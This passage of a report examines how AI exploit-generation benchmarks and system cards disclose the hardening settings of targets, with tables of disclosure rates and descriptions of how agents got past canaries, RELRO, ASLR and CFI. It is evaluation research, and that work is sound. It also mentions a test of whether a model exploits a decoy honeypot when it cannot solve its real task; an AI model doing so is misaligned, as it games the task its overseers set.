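centre     = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

For canaries, `p` is 0.6 and `n` is 25. The centre is 0.587 and the half-width is 0.179, so the interval runs from 41% to 77%.

The 60% figure is exact for this benchmark. The auditor needs the interval only when treating the 25 tasks as a sample of a larger set, such as all the tasks the benchmark's builders could have chosen. The formula also assumes a random sample, which real benchmarks often aren't. CyberBinGym, for example, selected its 100 tasks from 604 candidates to get a planned mix of bug types and difficulty.

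Now suppose one project supplies eight of the 25 tasks. All eight targets have canaries, but they are copies of three files. The other 17 tasks come from 11 other projects, and each has its own file. Each project uses canaries in either all of its targets or none.

| Unit | With a canary | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 15 | 25 | 60% |
| Distinct file | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Project | 5 | 12 | 42% |

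The large project raises the per-task rate, as Synology and QNAP did in the firmware survey. The interval of 41% to 77% is also too narrow because the tasks are not independent. An interval based on the 12 projects would run from 19% to 68%.

The separate percentages also don't show which defences occur together. With canaries in 15 targets and PIE in 12, the number of targets with both could be anything from two to 12. If the results are in one directory, with the JSON layout of checksec 3.0.1, this command counts the combinations:

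```
jq -r '.[0].checks | [.canary, .pie] | @tsv' results/*.json |
    sort | uniq -c
```

Suppose it gives the task counts below, and that a model tested with ASLR on solved nine of the 25 tasks.

| Canary | PIE | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 5 | 0 |
| On | Off | 10 | 4 |
| Off | On | 7 | 2 |
| Off | Off | 3 | 3 |

The model solved 36% of the tasks overall, including four with canaries and two with PIE, but none with both. Someone who knew only the overall solve rate and that 60% of targets had canaries and 48% had PIE might wrongly assume that the model had beaten the two together at least once.

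The table can't show that the combination stopped the model. Only five targets have both defences, and by the same formula, zero successes out of five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. The bugs in those five programs may also be harder for other reasons. To find out, the evaluator would have to rebuild the same targets with one or both defences off and run the model several times on each build.

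## What benchmark papers state about their targets

Most readers of a benchmark's results never scan the targets, so they depend on the paper for the hardening settings. Five papers from 2026 that test AI exploitation state 17 of the 43 settings that matter for their main results. The authors mostly state the settings they changed themselves and leave out those that came from compilers and build scripts.

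### A code for each setting

To compare papers, each setting in each report gets one of six codes:

- On: the authors name the setting and state that it was on.
- Off: they name it and state that it was off.
- Varied: they give results with it on and with it off.
- Files: they don't state it, but they have published targets or build files that should reveal it.
- Not stated: neither the report nor published files settle it.
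- n/a: the setting has no bearing on this kind of target.

The disclosure rate for a setting is then:

```
disclosure rate = (on + off + varied) / (all reports − n/a)
```

If a setting applies to four reports and two of them state it, the disclosure rate is 50%. "Files" counts as undisclosed because the reader still has to find the right file and scan it, and the authors may never have checked the setting.

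The codes refer to each report's main result, since that is the number other people quote. A general phrase such as "standard defences" does not count unless the report also names the setting. If a benchmark has several kinds of target, stating the setting for one kind is enough, which is a lenient rule.

The sample is five hand-picked works from 2026 in which agents must produce working exploits, or the main building blocks of one, against native code. They are ExploitGym, ExploitBench, CyberBinGym, the operating-system kernel benchmark KEX-bench from *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, and an experiment that the security researcher Sean Heelan describes in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Because the sample is not random, and ExploitGym and CyberBinGym share four authors, the rates describe these five works and are weak evidence about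 the field as a whole.

### ExploitGym names six switches

Wang and colleagues name a switch for every exploit mitigation they vary: `-fstack-protector` for canaries, `-fPIE` and `-pie` for PIE, the operating system's setting for ASLR, `v8_enable_sandbox` for the V8 heap sandbox, `nokaslr` for kernel address randomisation and `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone` for user namespaces. Someone rebuilding the benchmark could reproduce all six, so each gets the code "varied".

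They do not mention RELRO, FORTIFY, NX, CFI or the shadow stack, and they give no level for the canaries beyond the option's name.

When Wang and colleagues write that mitigations were disabled, they mean canaries, PIE and ASLR. The settings they don't mention probably differ between targets, because the 520 ordinary programs come from 161 projects, each with its own build script. Some targets with mitigations disabled could still have had full RELRO or FORTIFY, and some with "mitigations on" could have lacked both.

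A reader can sometimes work out an unreported setting from the description of an exploit. In the paper's one detailed example, GPT-5.4 redirected a virtual call (a kind of indirect call) in V8 to an unrelated C library function. Clang's CFI is designed to stop this, so it was probably off for that call. This is weak evidence about the other 184 V8 targets, although they may well share build options.

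In the same example, Wang and colleagues write that the test had disabled ASLR, the V8 heap sandbox and the "renderer" sandbox. The renderer is the Chrome process that displays web pages, and its sandbox is a process sandbox. But their list of switches for V8 includes only ASLR and the heap sandbox, and their target is d8, a small program that runs V8 without the browser and so has no renderer. Either they used a different setup for this example or the wording is imprecise. The code for ExploitGym's V8 targets matches the list.

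Some of the bugs in the kernel targets come from syzbot, Google's automated kernel-testing service, which supplies a ready-built kernel with each report. These kernels often contain a sanitizer, but the paper does not state whether the ones for these bugs did.

The abstract gives even less information. It reports 157 and 120 exploits without stating that the targets' mitigations were off, then adds that models still have some success when defences are on. The warning directly below it, that the experiments ran with "safeguards disabled", refers to the models' safeguards, not the targets' mitigations.

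### ExploitBench and "every deployed mitigation"

Lee and Brumley write that their measurements use default release builds "with every deployed mitigation enabled". They name the V8 heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries, and mention but don't list other mitigations designed together with the engine. Epoch AI names the same three in its description of the benchmark.

The target is again d8. Lee and Brumley added about 1,000 lines of code to it for grading and disabled its built-in functions for reading files and running commands, since an agent could otherwise cheat with a line of script. The phrase "every deployed mitigation" can therefore cover at most the mitigations in the engine's default build and those the operating system adds. It can't include Chrome's process sandbox, which is deployed on every desktop that runs the browser but is not part of d8.

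General phrases get no credit because they can cover settings that the target doesn't have. If ExploitBench's general phrase counted, the benchmark would get "on" for all ten settings that apply to it, including a process sandbox that its target lacks. When only named settings count, it gets "on" for three.

The default d8 build may also differ from the V8 build in a released copy of Chrome, because the two use different build configurations. Lee and Brumley describe the attack surface as having the same configuration as in real life. This seems fair for the heap sandbox, which matters most here, but the paper doesn't give enough information to confirm it for CFI or FORTIFY.

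The published files make up for much of this. Lee and Brumley have released all their containers and took unusual care to keep them from changing. They pinned the Debian base image by its hash, took every system package from a dated snapshot, and pinned the version of each V8 dependency. Old benchmarks often become hard to rebuild because a compiler or library has changed, and a new compiler can bring new default hardening options. Someone who rebuilds an ExploitBench image in two years should get the same hardening settings in the file as the agents faced in May 2026.

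An auditor still has to choose the right file, since each image contains nine builds of d8. Five are of the vulnerable version and four are of the fixed one, and four builds contain a sanitizer. The grader tests exploits against the vulnerable release build at `/rlenv/binaries/vuln/release/d8`. Scanning that file with checksec should show its PIE, NX and RELRO settings and give partial evidence on FORTIFY and CFI.

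ASLR could still be off on the host, because pinning the image does not fix the host's settings. Three of the 16 scored steps test whether the exploit can find the randomised address of the main program, the C library or the stack. If ASLR were off, an agent could pass these steps with addresses that never change, so an unexpectedly high score on them would be a warning sign. The shadow stack also depends on the host, so it gets the code "not stated".

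### Heelan's experiment with QuickJS

Heelan made the target's defences part of the experiment. He used QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and a previously unknown bug that his own bug-finding agent had discovered in it. Since no exploit for the bug existed, the models could not have memorised one. He then built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave them six scenarios.

The scenarios differed in their mitigations, objectives (such as opening a command shell or writing a file) and extra constraints (such as a ban on fixed addresses in the exploit). Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens each. Together, the agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour per task.

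For the hardest scenario, Heelan lists the settings in one sentence: ASLR, non-executable memory, full RELRO, fine-grained CFI on the QuickJS program, a hardware shadow stack and a system-call filter that stopped the exploit from starting a shell. He had also removed every QuickJS function for accessing files or the operating system. The agent had to write a given text to a given file. GPT-5.2 succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens, and the run cost about $50.

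This list is the most informative in the sample, partly because the words "on the QuickJS binary" limit the CFI claim to the engine's own code and leave out the C library. GPT-5.2's solution chained function calls through the part of the C library that runs when a program exits. If Heelan had written only "CFI on", a reader might have concluded that the model had beaten CFI in general. He also notes that the exploits use known gaps in the defences and don't break any of them in a new way.

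The list omits PIE, canaries and FORTIFY. PIE is the most important omission, because without it ASLR does not move the engine's own code. Heelan has published the code for rerunning everything, so these three settings are coded "files".

Heelan's experiment shows which defences agents can get past, but is less useful for measuring how much each defence contributes. The objective and constraints changed along with the mitigations, and the post gives no success rate out of ten for each scenario. The two scenarios that Opus 4.5 failed could have been harder because of the defences, the objective or both. QuickJS is also at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, as Heelan points out, so his results don't carry over directly to V8.

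### Two benchmarks from autumn 2026

Wijayadi and colleagues call CyberBinGym's original builds "realistic deployment configurations" in their introduction, but label them "non-hardened" in the results table for a later run with extra defences. They don't list the settings of the original builds, which they used for the headline result of 20 exploits in 100 tasks.

CyberBinGym is much clearer about its re-run of the 20 exploited tasks. It names the five defences that were turned on, and its discussion shows that ASLR was on too. If the code referred to the re-run, CyberBinGym would count as stating six of its nine relevant settings instead of none.

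"Non-hardened" could mean that all five of those settings were off. Two of them seem to have been off in at least one target, task 13345. The agent's original exploit overwrote the table of library addresses, which full RELRO would have prevented, and in the re-run the same overflow ended at a canary check. The original build therefore had neither full RELRO nor a working canary in the faulty function. Such a build would be realistic for a cheap router but unusual for a package in a current Linux distribution. It is less likely that NX was off, because compilers normally make the stack non-executable unless told otherwise.

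The agents often looked up the settings themselves. Wijayadi and colleagues counted the commands in the logs and found that agents ran checksec, Kimi Code most of all. The logs therefore probably already contain the settings of some targets, and the researchers could publish them without new scans.

The two exploits that survived the hardening also depended on conditions that no list of compiler options would include. One used addresses that the target printed in its diagnostic messages, which made ASLR weaker than usual. The other opened many connections until a guess about addresses succeeded. Both changed data that canaries and RELRO do not protect. Wijayadi and colleagues rightly caution that the agent avoided some of the enabled defences rather than defeating them all.

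Related papers also use "standard" to mean different things. In ExploitGym, the standard defences for ordinary programs are canaries and ASLR with PIE. In CyberBinGym, "standard binary hardening" also includes full RELRO, NX and FORTIFY. The lists differ even though four people worked on both benchmarks, so a reader can't infer from the word "standard" which defences it covers.

KEX-bench tests agents on 25 Linux tasks and 20 Windows tasks. Settings for ordinary programs, such as PIE and RELRO, don't apply to a kernel. Kernel address randomisation must be on in the Linux tasks that ask the agent to find the kernel's randomised address. The benchmark's developers explain that randomisation would be little obstacle on Windows, because an ordinary program can get the addresses it needs from the system.

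The benchmark's developers build a separate Linux kernel for each bug, with the components that bug requires, and do not list the kernel's other defences. Two settings appear only in accounts of individual runs. In one run, the agent entered a user namespace, so unprivileged processes could evidently create them in that task. In another, the agent benefited from a kernel option, `CONFIG_MEMCG_KMEM`, being off. With the option off, two kinds of kernel data share the same areas of memory, which made it easier to place one next to the other. Few people would think of this option as a defence, but its setting affected how the agent could exploit the bug. The developers have published the benchmark's configuration, so an auditor can check the Linux kernels. They list stronger mitigations among the things they did not cover.

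### The rates

The last column gives the number of works that disclose the setting for their main result, out of those to which the setting applies. Heelan's post has no single main score, so its codes refer to the hardest scenario. An asterisk means that CyberBinGym states that the setting was on for the re-run.

| Setting | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | Heelan | CyberBinGym | KEX-bench | Disclosed |
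|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | Varied | On | Files | Not stated* | n/a | 2 of 4 |
| PIE | Varied | Files | Files | Not stated* | n/a | 1 of 4 |
| ASLR | Varied | On | On | Not stated* | n/a | 3 of 4 |
| NX | Not stated | Files | On | Not stated* | n/a | 1 of 4 |
| RELRO | Not stated | Files | On | Not stated* | n/a | 1 of 4 |
| FORTIFY | Not stated | Files | Files | Not stated* | n/a | 0 of 4 |
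| CFI | Not stated | Files | On | Not stated | n/a | 1 of 4 |
| Shadow stack | Not stated | Not stated | On | Not stated | n/a | 1 of 4 |
| V8 heap sandbox | Varied | On | n/a | n/a | n/a | 2 of 2 |
| Kernel address randomisation | Varied | n/a | n/a | n/a | On | 2 of 2 |
| User namespaces | Varied | n/a | n/a | n/a | Files | 1 of 2 |
| System-call filter or process sandbox | On | Not stated | On | Not stated | Files | 2 of 5 |

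ASLR has the highest rate among the settings for ordinary programs, at 75%, followed by canaries at 50%. PIE, NX, RELRO, CFI and the shadow stack are each at 25%, and FORTIFY is at zero. Each of these rows covers only four works, so one paper changes a rate by 25 percentage points. A confidence interval would be misleading because the works are not a random sample.

The rows add up to 17 disclosed settings out of 43 relevant ones, or 40%. ExploitGym discloses seven of 12, ExploitBench three of 10, Heelan's experiment six of nine, CyberBinGym none of nine and KEX-bench one of three. Using CyberBinGym's re-run instead of its main run would raise the total to 23, or 53%. These totals are a rough guide at best, because they treat all settings as equally important. For example, ExploitBench's three include the one that matters most for V8 bugs.

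The generous rule about several kinds of target also affects ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues mention canaries and PIE only for ordinary programs, so a stricter coder would mark both as "not stated" for the benchmark's 185 V8 targets. The process sandbox is coded "on" because the kernel tasks use nsjail.

A likely explanation for the gaps is that researchers report the settings they chose themselves. Wang and colleagues built six switches and named all six. Heelan added his defences by hand and listed them. Wijayadi and colleagues named the defences they turned on for the re-run but not those of the builds they started with. NX, RELRO and FORTIFY usually come from a compiler's defaults or a project's build script, so a researcher can finish a whole benchmark without making a decision about them. A general lack of care is an unlikely cause, because all five works state the agent's limits exactly.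 Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per bug, Lee and Brumley 300 turns, and Wijayadi and colleagues a nominal 1,000 calls to the model. KEX-bench allows 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows.

### Benchmarks outside the count

Many well-known security benchmarks don't require an exploit. CyberGym (1,507 tasks) and SEC-bench require an input that triggers a known bug. Lee and Brumley describe them as scoring a crash or a sanitizer's error report. Canaries and RELRO have almost no effect on such a score, so most hardening settings would be reported as "n/a". The same is true of benchmarks built on web flaws, such as BountyBench.

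CyberGym is relevant because ExploitGym and CyberBinGym both took bugs from it. Each team rebuilt the programs, so the hardening settings come from those rebuilds. An auditor with the two teams' build scripts could answer most of the open questions in the table.

An older group of benchmarks uses capture-the-flag challenges. NYU CTF Bench has 200 of them and Cybench has 40, according to Wang and colleagues. *PwnGPT* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes another, built from binary exploitation challenges and used to develop a system that writes exploits automatically. Competition organisers choose the defences for each challenge as part of the puzzle, so one may have canaries and the next may not. A benchmark paper would therefore need to list the settings for each challenge rather than give a single statement for the whole set. Heelan thinks tests based on such challenges don't show whether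 models can attack well-defended real software, which is one reason more recent benchmarks use real bugs.

### The argument over turning mitigations off

Lee and Brumley object to tests that disable deployed mitigations because this changes the capability being measured. A Google programme pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a given bug against the deployed version of V8, and Lee and Brumley want to know whether a model can do that work. A model that succeeds only with the heap sandbox off has not done it, but a test that checks for a captured flag scores that model the same as one that succeeds with the sandbox on.

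Wang and colleagues argue for testing with the defences both on and off. Security engineers can see how well established defences hold up against AI attackers, and AI researchers can see whether a model can work through several obstacles in a row. Neither group could learn this from a single score, because a failure with the defences on may mean either that the model couldn't exploit the bug at all or that it got stuck on one defence.

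Including targets without defences also makes it easier to compare models, because most models score zero if every test is very hard. In ExploitBench's main setting, none of the eight publicly available models reached code execution on any bug. Lee and Brumley can still compare them by how far they got through the 16 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control over V8's objects or memory inside the sandbox on 16 of the 41 bugs, GPT-5.5 on 13 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on none.

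The steps also give some information about the sandbox's effect, even when no run turns it off. Claude Opus 4.7 reached this stage on 12 bugs but never escaped the sandbox. The sandbox was therefore a likely obstacle, but only a run without it could show whether the model would otherwise have succeeded.

This approach would be hard to copy for ordinary programs because Lee and Brumley wrote their checks into V8 itself, and doing the same for 161 projects would take an enormous amount of work. They accept that ExploitGym's flag is the better choice for measuring what share of bugs allow any code execution.

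Their objection is strong against a benchmark that tests only unprotected targets. It is weaker against ExploitGym, which reports results with protections on and off, although its abstract gives numbers only for the easier setting. Testing both ways also makes good reporting more important, because readers can't fully interpret the comparison without knowing which protections were on in each run. ExploitGym states whether canaries, PIE and ASLR were on in each run, but not which other protections were active in both.

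## What AI developers and outside evaluators state

Most people who hear about a model's exploitation score get it from the developer's system card, directly or secondhand. Two of Anthropic's cards, from July and September 2026, each state four of the 40 target settings that matter for their exploitation tests, or 10%, compared with 40% for the five benchmark papers. Both cards make clear that the model's own safeguards were off in all of these tests.

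The codes are the same as for the papers, but each test is coded separately because one card can cover several kinds of target. The sample is the two cards and the May 2026 post by Cheng and colleagues. All three come from Anthropic, so the rates describe only one company. The sample excludes the cards for GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, where disclosure may be better or worse. The UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular run many of their tests on simulated networks, which need a different list of defences.

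### Four tests in the Claude Mythos 5.1 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports Mythos 5.1's results on four exploitation tests. The best documented is ExploitBench, in which the model reached full code execution in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic says the V8 heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries were on, the same three defences that Lee and Brumley name in their paper. Anthropic used the benchmark's own test software, so a reader can probably find most of the other settings in the published containers.

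The Firefox 147 test starts from 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in that version of the browser. The model has to develop an exploit that copies a secret into another directory. The exploit targets a small program that runs SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the rest of the browser. Anthropic writes that this program lacks "the browser's process sandbox and other defense-in-depth mitigations". The process sandbox is therefore coded as "off". The other mitigations get no credit because a reader can't tell which ones Anthropic means.

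Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, but how impressive that is depends on which mitigations were on, and they are not named. If ASLR was off, the model could skip finding addresses, the step where agents most often got stuck in the capture-the-flag study by Fujiwara and colleagues. If ASLR was on, the model got past it almost every time. The 245 successes could also come from a much smaller number of bugs, because part of the task is to look through the available crashes and pick a promising one. The 98% success rate is therefore not the share of bugs the model can exploit.

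OSS-Fuzz is an internal Anthropic test named after a Google project for finding bugs in open-source software. The model gets about 830 entry points into 228 projects and has to find a bug by itself, then exploit it as fully as it can. A crash scores 0.2, and control over what the program executes next scores 1.0. Anthropic does not state any hardening setting for these programs. It calls the builds "fully patched", but that refers to fixes for known bugs, not to defences added by the compiler.

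The settings can change a score on this scale. If a model finds an overflow that reaches a return address, the exploit could score 1.0 without a canary, but the same overflow might score 0.2 with one because the program stops at the check. A sanitizer would usually stop the program earlier. Google's project normally builds programs with sanitizers, and Anthropic doesn't mention whether it removed them. Mythos 5.1 got the top score on 17 targets, so at least those builds probably had no sanitizers.

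| Model | Trials with any score above 0 | Targets with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

The three models are about equally good at finding a bug but differ in how often they can take control of the program. Exploit mitigations have little effect on finding a bug but can greatly affect how often a model takes control, so the missing settings affect the part of the test that separates the models.

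The fourth test is ExploitGym. Anthropic explains that each target can run with standard mitigations on or off, and lists ASLR, canaries, the V8 heap sandbox and kernel address randomisation. A chart gives the number of successes within two hours and within six, but Anthropic doesn't specify in the text or the chart's caption whether the mitigations were on. Claude Mythos Preview had 157 successes with mitigations off and 45 with them on.

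Naming a switch without giving its position doesn't count as disclosure, so all four mitigations get the code "not stated".

| Setting | ExploitBench | OSS-Fuzz | Firefox 147 | ExploitGym | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | On | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 1 of 4 |
| ASLR | On | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 1 of 4 |
| PIE | Files | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0 of 4 |
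| NX | Files | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0 of 4 |
| RELRO | Files | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0 of 4 |
| FORTIFY | Files | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0 of 4 |
| CFI | Files | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0 of 4 |
| Shadow stack | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0 of 4 |
| V8 heap sandbox | On | n/a | n/a | Not stated | 1 of 2 |
| Kernel address randomisation | n/a | n/a | n/a | Not stated | 0 of 1 |
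| User namespaces | n/a | n/a | n/a | Not stated | 0 of 1 |
| System-call filter or process sandbox | Not stated | Not stated | Off | Not stated | 1 of 4 |

### Whose mitigations were off?

Anthropic was clearer about ExploitGym in May, when Cheng and colleagues wrote that they ran it with "security mitigations toggled off". The phrase must refer to the target's mitigations, because the previous paragraph of their post names the V8 heap sandbox and kernel address randomisation as mitigations that an evaluator can switch on or off.

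The benchmark also shrank from 898 tasks in the post to 869 in the September card, with 18 fewer ordinary programs, four fewer V8 targets and seven fewer kernel targets. This makes scores slightly harder to compare, but it matters much less than the mitigations. Even if Mythos Preview's 157 successes had included all 29 missing tasks, its score would only have dropped to 128 without them.

In the July card for Claude Opus 5, which came between the post and the September card, Anthropic ends the caption of its ExploitGym chart with "This evaluation was run with our default security mitigations turned off." The wording is almost the same as in May, and the text above the chart uses "mitigations" for ASLR and canaries, so a reader could easily conclude that the targets were unprotected.

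The sentence probably refers to the model, though. Anthropic puts the same sentence under its results for CyScenarioBench, a test from Irregular in which the model attacks a simulated company network. According to the card, that network includes "responsive defensive monitoring". If the sentence referred to the target, Anthropic would have switched off defences that it had just described as a feature of the test.

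The rest of the card also suggests that "mitigations" means limits on the model. The "Mitigations" section describes a probe that screens the model's internal activity and a classifier that can block a conversation. It also describes an option for some business customers to have "mitigations" removed for security testing, and those can only be limits on the model. The OSS-Fuzz caption has "all safeguards turned off" in the same position. "Our default" would also be an odd way for Anthropic to describe defences in Firefox or the Linux kernel.

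Anthropic never defines the phrase, so some doubt remains, mostly for ExploitGym, where both readings make sense. But the same sentence appears under all three charts, and it would be strange for its meaning to change under one of them. The best reading is that the model's safeguards were off in all three tests and that the card doesn't give the state of ExploitGym's targets. Those targets were probably unprotected too, since the mitigations were off in the original paper's main runs and in Anthropic's own runs in May.

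Bax (2026), in *It was in the system card*, quotes the captions and takes them to mean "safeguards off", without discussing the other reading, that the target's defences were off. Bax credits Anthropic with disclosing the condition every time, which is fair for the model's safeguards. The security company NeuralTrust shortens the Firefox caption to "run with default mitigations off". Without the word "our", a security engineer would probably think this meant the browser's defences. Both readings are true of this test, since the model had no safeguards and the target had no process sandbox.

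By September, Anthropic had replaced the ambiguous sentence. The Mythos 5.1 card states once, before all the results, that the tests ran "with safeguards off". This clearly refers to the model's safeguards, but it leaves readers of the ExploitGym chart without even an ambiguous hint about the target's hardening.

### Scores from OpenAI

Readers can sometimes work out the main settings from the name of a benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post announcing that model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench in its opening paragraph without describing the target. If OpenAI used the standard builds, a reader who looks up the ExploitBench paper can be fairly confident that the V8 heap sandbox was on.

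The name ExploitGym doesn't identify the hardening settings used, because the evaluator chooses them for each run. OpenAI's description of Astra's test leaves out the settings.

The settings may also affect OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a section on whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, or decoy, while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. Turning on mitigations can make an ExploitGym problem much harder and perhaps impossible. If a model is more likely to exploit a decoy when it can't solve the real task, the mitigations could change the result of this test.

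### Simulated networks and private challenges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. An agent there often doesn't need to exploit a memory bug, because AISI builds in weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Antivirus software, network settings and people watching for intruders usually matter more than canaries and RELRO, which matter only if the agent attacks a program with a memory bug.

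Anthropic's July card reprints AISI's findings on an early version of Opus 5, which describe these defences. Opus 5 completed a range called "The Last Ones" in eight of 10 attempts. A similar range, "Doing Life", adds antivirus software on every machine, disables old network protocols and requires signed traffic. No model had completed it, although Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. AISI states that nobody actively responds to the attack in this range.

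Readers therefore know which defences AISI added and which important one was missing, and they can compare the results with those from a less protected network. This comparison is less exact than ExploitGym's, which uses the same bug with the mitigations on and off. "Doing Life" is only similar to "The Last Ones", so other differences between the networks could also explain some of the drop in completed runs.

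The AI Security Institute's newest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design went through threat modelling and a security review. The abstract also states that the models' cyber safeguards were off and that the results don't reflect public use.

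GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. The first paragraph of Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) states three conditions: the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error had given the model a head start. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, mentions none of these conditions, but the article's one-line summary includes "with safeguards off".

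The model's setting reached the press, possibly because AISI put it in the abstract. ExploitGym's abstract leaves out the targets' setting, so a journalist who read only the abstract could not have reported it. Two cases are weak evidence, but evaluators could easily include these settings in their abstracts.

Irregular keeps the challenges in CyScenarioBench private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Outsiders therefore can't scan the targets and rely entirely on what Irregular and its clients publish. Anthropic describes containers with realistic operating systems, authentic service configurations, monitoring and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are about security, but it names no exploit mitigations. The word "realistic" suggests normal defaults, but even ASLR depends on how Irregular set up its own machines, because containers use their host's kernel.

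The same problem affects Irregular's conclusions. According to Bax, Irregular's June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol found clear limitations against "hardened targets". Without a list of defences, the phrase could describe programs compiled with a full set of hardening options or a network with good passwords and an alert security team. Irregular could publish the list without compromising the challenges, since a future model would learn very little about the solution from knowing that a program has PIE and full RELRO.

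### Cards compared with papers

Anthropic states 11 of 102 relevant settings (11%) across the May post and the two cards. The July and September cards get the same codes on the four tests they share. If the July card's ambiguous caption did refer to the target, the card would gain four settings for ExploitGym, raising Anthropic's total to 15 (15%). The five benchmark papers state 17 of 43.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the difference because the cards include OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, which the sample of papers does not. Comparing descriptions of the same benchmark is fairer.

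| Benchmark | Paper | Anthropic's post, May | Opus 5 card, July | Mythos 5.1 card, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ExploitGym | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

For ExploitBench, the cards match the paper, while the post names only the V8 heap sandbox. For ExploitGym, the paper disclosed seven settings, and the July card, published about two months later, disclosed none. The post is credited with disclosing two, the V8 heap sandbox and kernel address randomisation. The post's phrase "security mitigations toggled off" very likely covers canaries and ASLR too, but only a reader who knows the benchmark could work that out.

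Anthropic may have left out the settings because it thought they were obvious from the benchmark, or it may have lost the detail when it reused text from an earlier document. The July and September descriptions of ExploitGym are nearly identical, which fits the second explanation. Lack of space is a poor explanation, since the phrase in the post is only four words long and the September card has more than 200 pages.

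In the papers, researchers tended to report the settings they chose themselves. The cards mostly fit this pattern. Anthropic reliably reports whether it turned off its own safeguards, which is its own decision, while a target's compiler options come with the benchmark or an open-source project. ExploitGym is the exception, because someone has to choose the mitigations for each run. That person would know which ones were on, so this is probably the easiest reporting gap to close.

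### How the Firefox score lost its conditions

The Firefox 147 test has no benchmark paper, so the first account of it is Anthropic's April post about Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that the model developed working "JavaScript shell exploits" 181 times. A specialist would understand from the word "shell" that the target was the JavaScript engine running by itself, but other readers could easily miss this.

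In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and a more restricted version, Claude Fable 5, and described both in a *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Anthropic repeats this figure in the July card and notes the missing process sandbox in the description of the test, two paragraphs above the result.

Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, an article about the June release, says in its key takeaways that Fable 5 can "find and weaponize software vulnerabilities in 88.4% of attempts", compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. That sentence doesn't mention Firefox, the JavaScript shell or the missing sandbox, so it presents a result from one unprotected engine as a claim about software in general.

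The sentence has two other mistakes. The test supplied the crashes, so the model didn't find the vulnerabilities. The score is also for Mythos 5 without safeguards, while ordinary customers got Fable 5 with them. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 intervened so consistently in cyber tests that it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8, which takes over when a request is blocked. If Fable 5's safeguards worked equally well, a customer who tried this test would have got a result closer to 8.8% than to 88.4%.

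Bax keeps the name of the test and the number of trials, but describes the task as exploiting crashes "in a real browser". Although the crashes came from a real browser, the exploits ran in the shell, where an attacker doesn't have to escape from the process sandbox. Bax later says only that Mythos 5 turned vulnerabilities into working exploits in 88.4% of trials. Bax is a careful writer who had read the card and praised its openness, but the article still omits the target's most important setting.

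Some coverage kept the sentence about the missing sandbox. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile review of the Mythos Preview card, quotes it in full and objects that "The Firefox test is not Firefox." The objection is right about the target but understates the result. Running code inside the JavaScript engine is a real first stage of many browser attacks, and the score is good evidence about that stage. It provides no evidence about the sandbox escape that an attacker would need next.

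Failing to name the test can also make a model look weaker. On the day Anthropic released Opus 5, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model "scored zero" on an internal Anthropic benchmark for exploiting vulnerabilities. The card published that day reports that Opus 5 produced 131 working exploits in the Firefox test and reached full code execution 99 times on ExploitBench. Both reports could be correct if the unnamed benchmark was much harder, perhaps because its targets had more defences. Without the benchmark's name or settings, a reader can't tell whether the zero is a mistake or a useful result about protected software.

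## A minimal reporting standard for target hardening

Evaluators could close most of these gaps by publishing each score with a hardening record, a structured list of the target's hardening settings. The record proposed here includes a field only if changing its value would change how a reader interprets the score.

ASLR clearly belongs in the standard, because agents often get stuck on finding addresses. NX belongs too. Nearly all modern programs use it, but a reader who learned that it was off would be much less impressed by an exploit. The standard can leave out compiler warning options, even though OpenSSF recommends many of them to developers, because they only point out possible mistakes in the source code and don't change the compiled program.

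The agent's time limit and its access to source code also affect how to read a score. Evaluators already report these well, so the record mostly leaves them out.

### Rules borrowed from STREAM

The closest precedent is STREAM, a standard for reporting how AI models score on tests related to chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They think extending the standard to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward.

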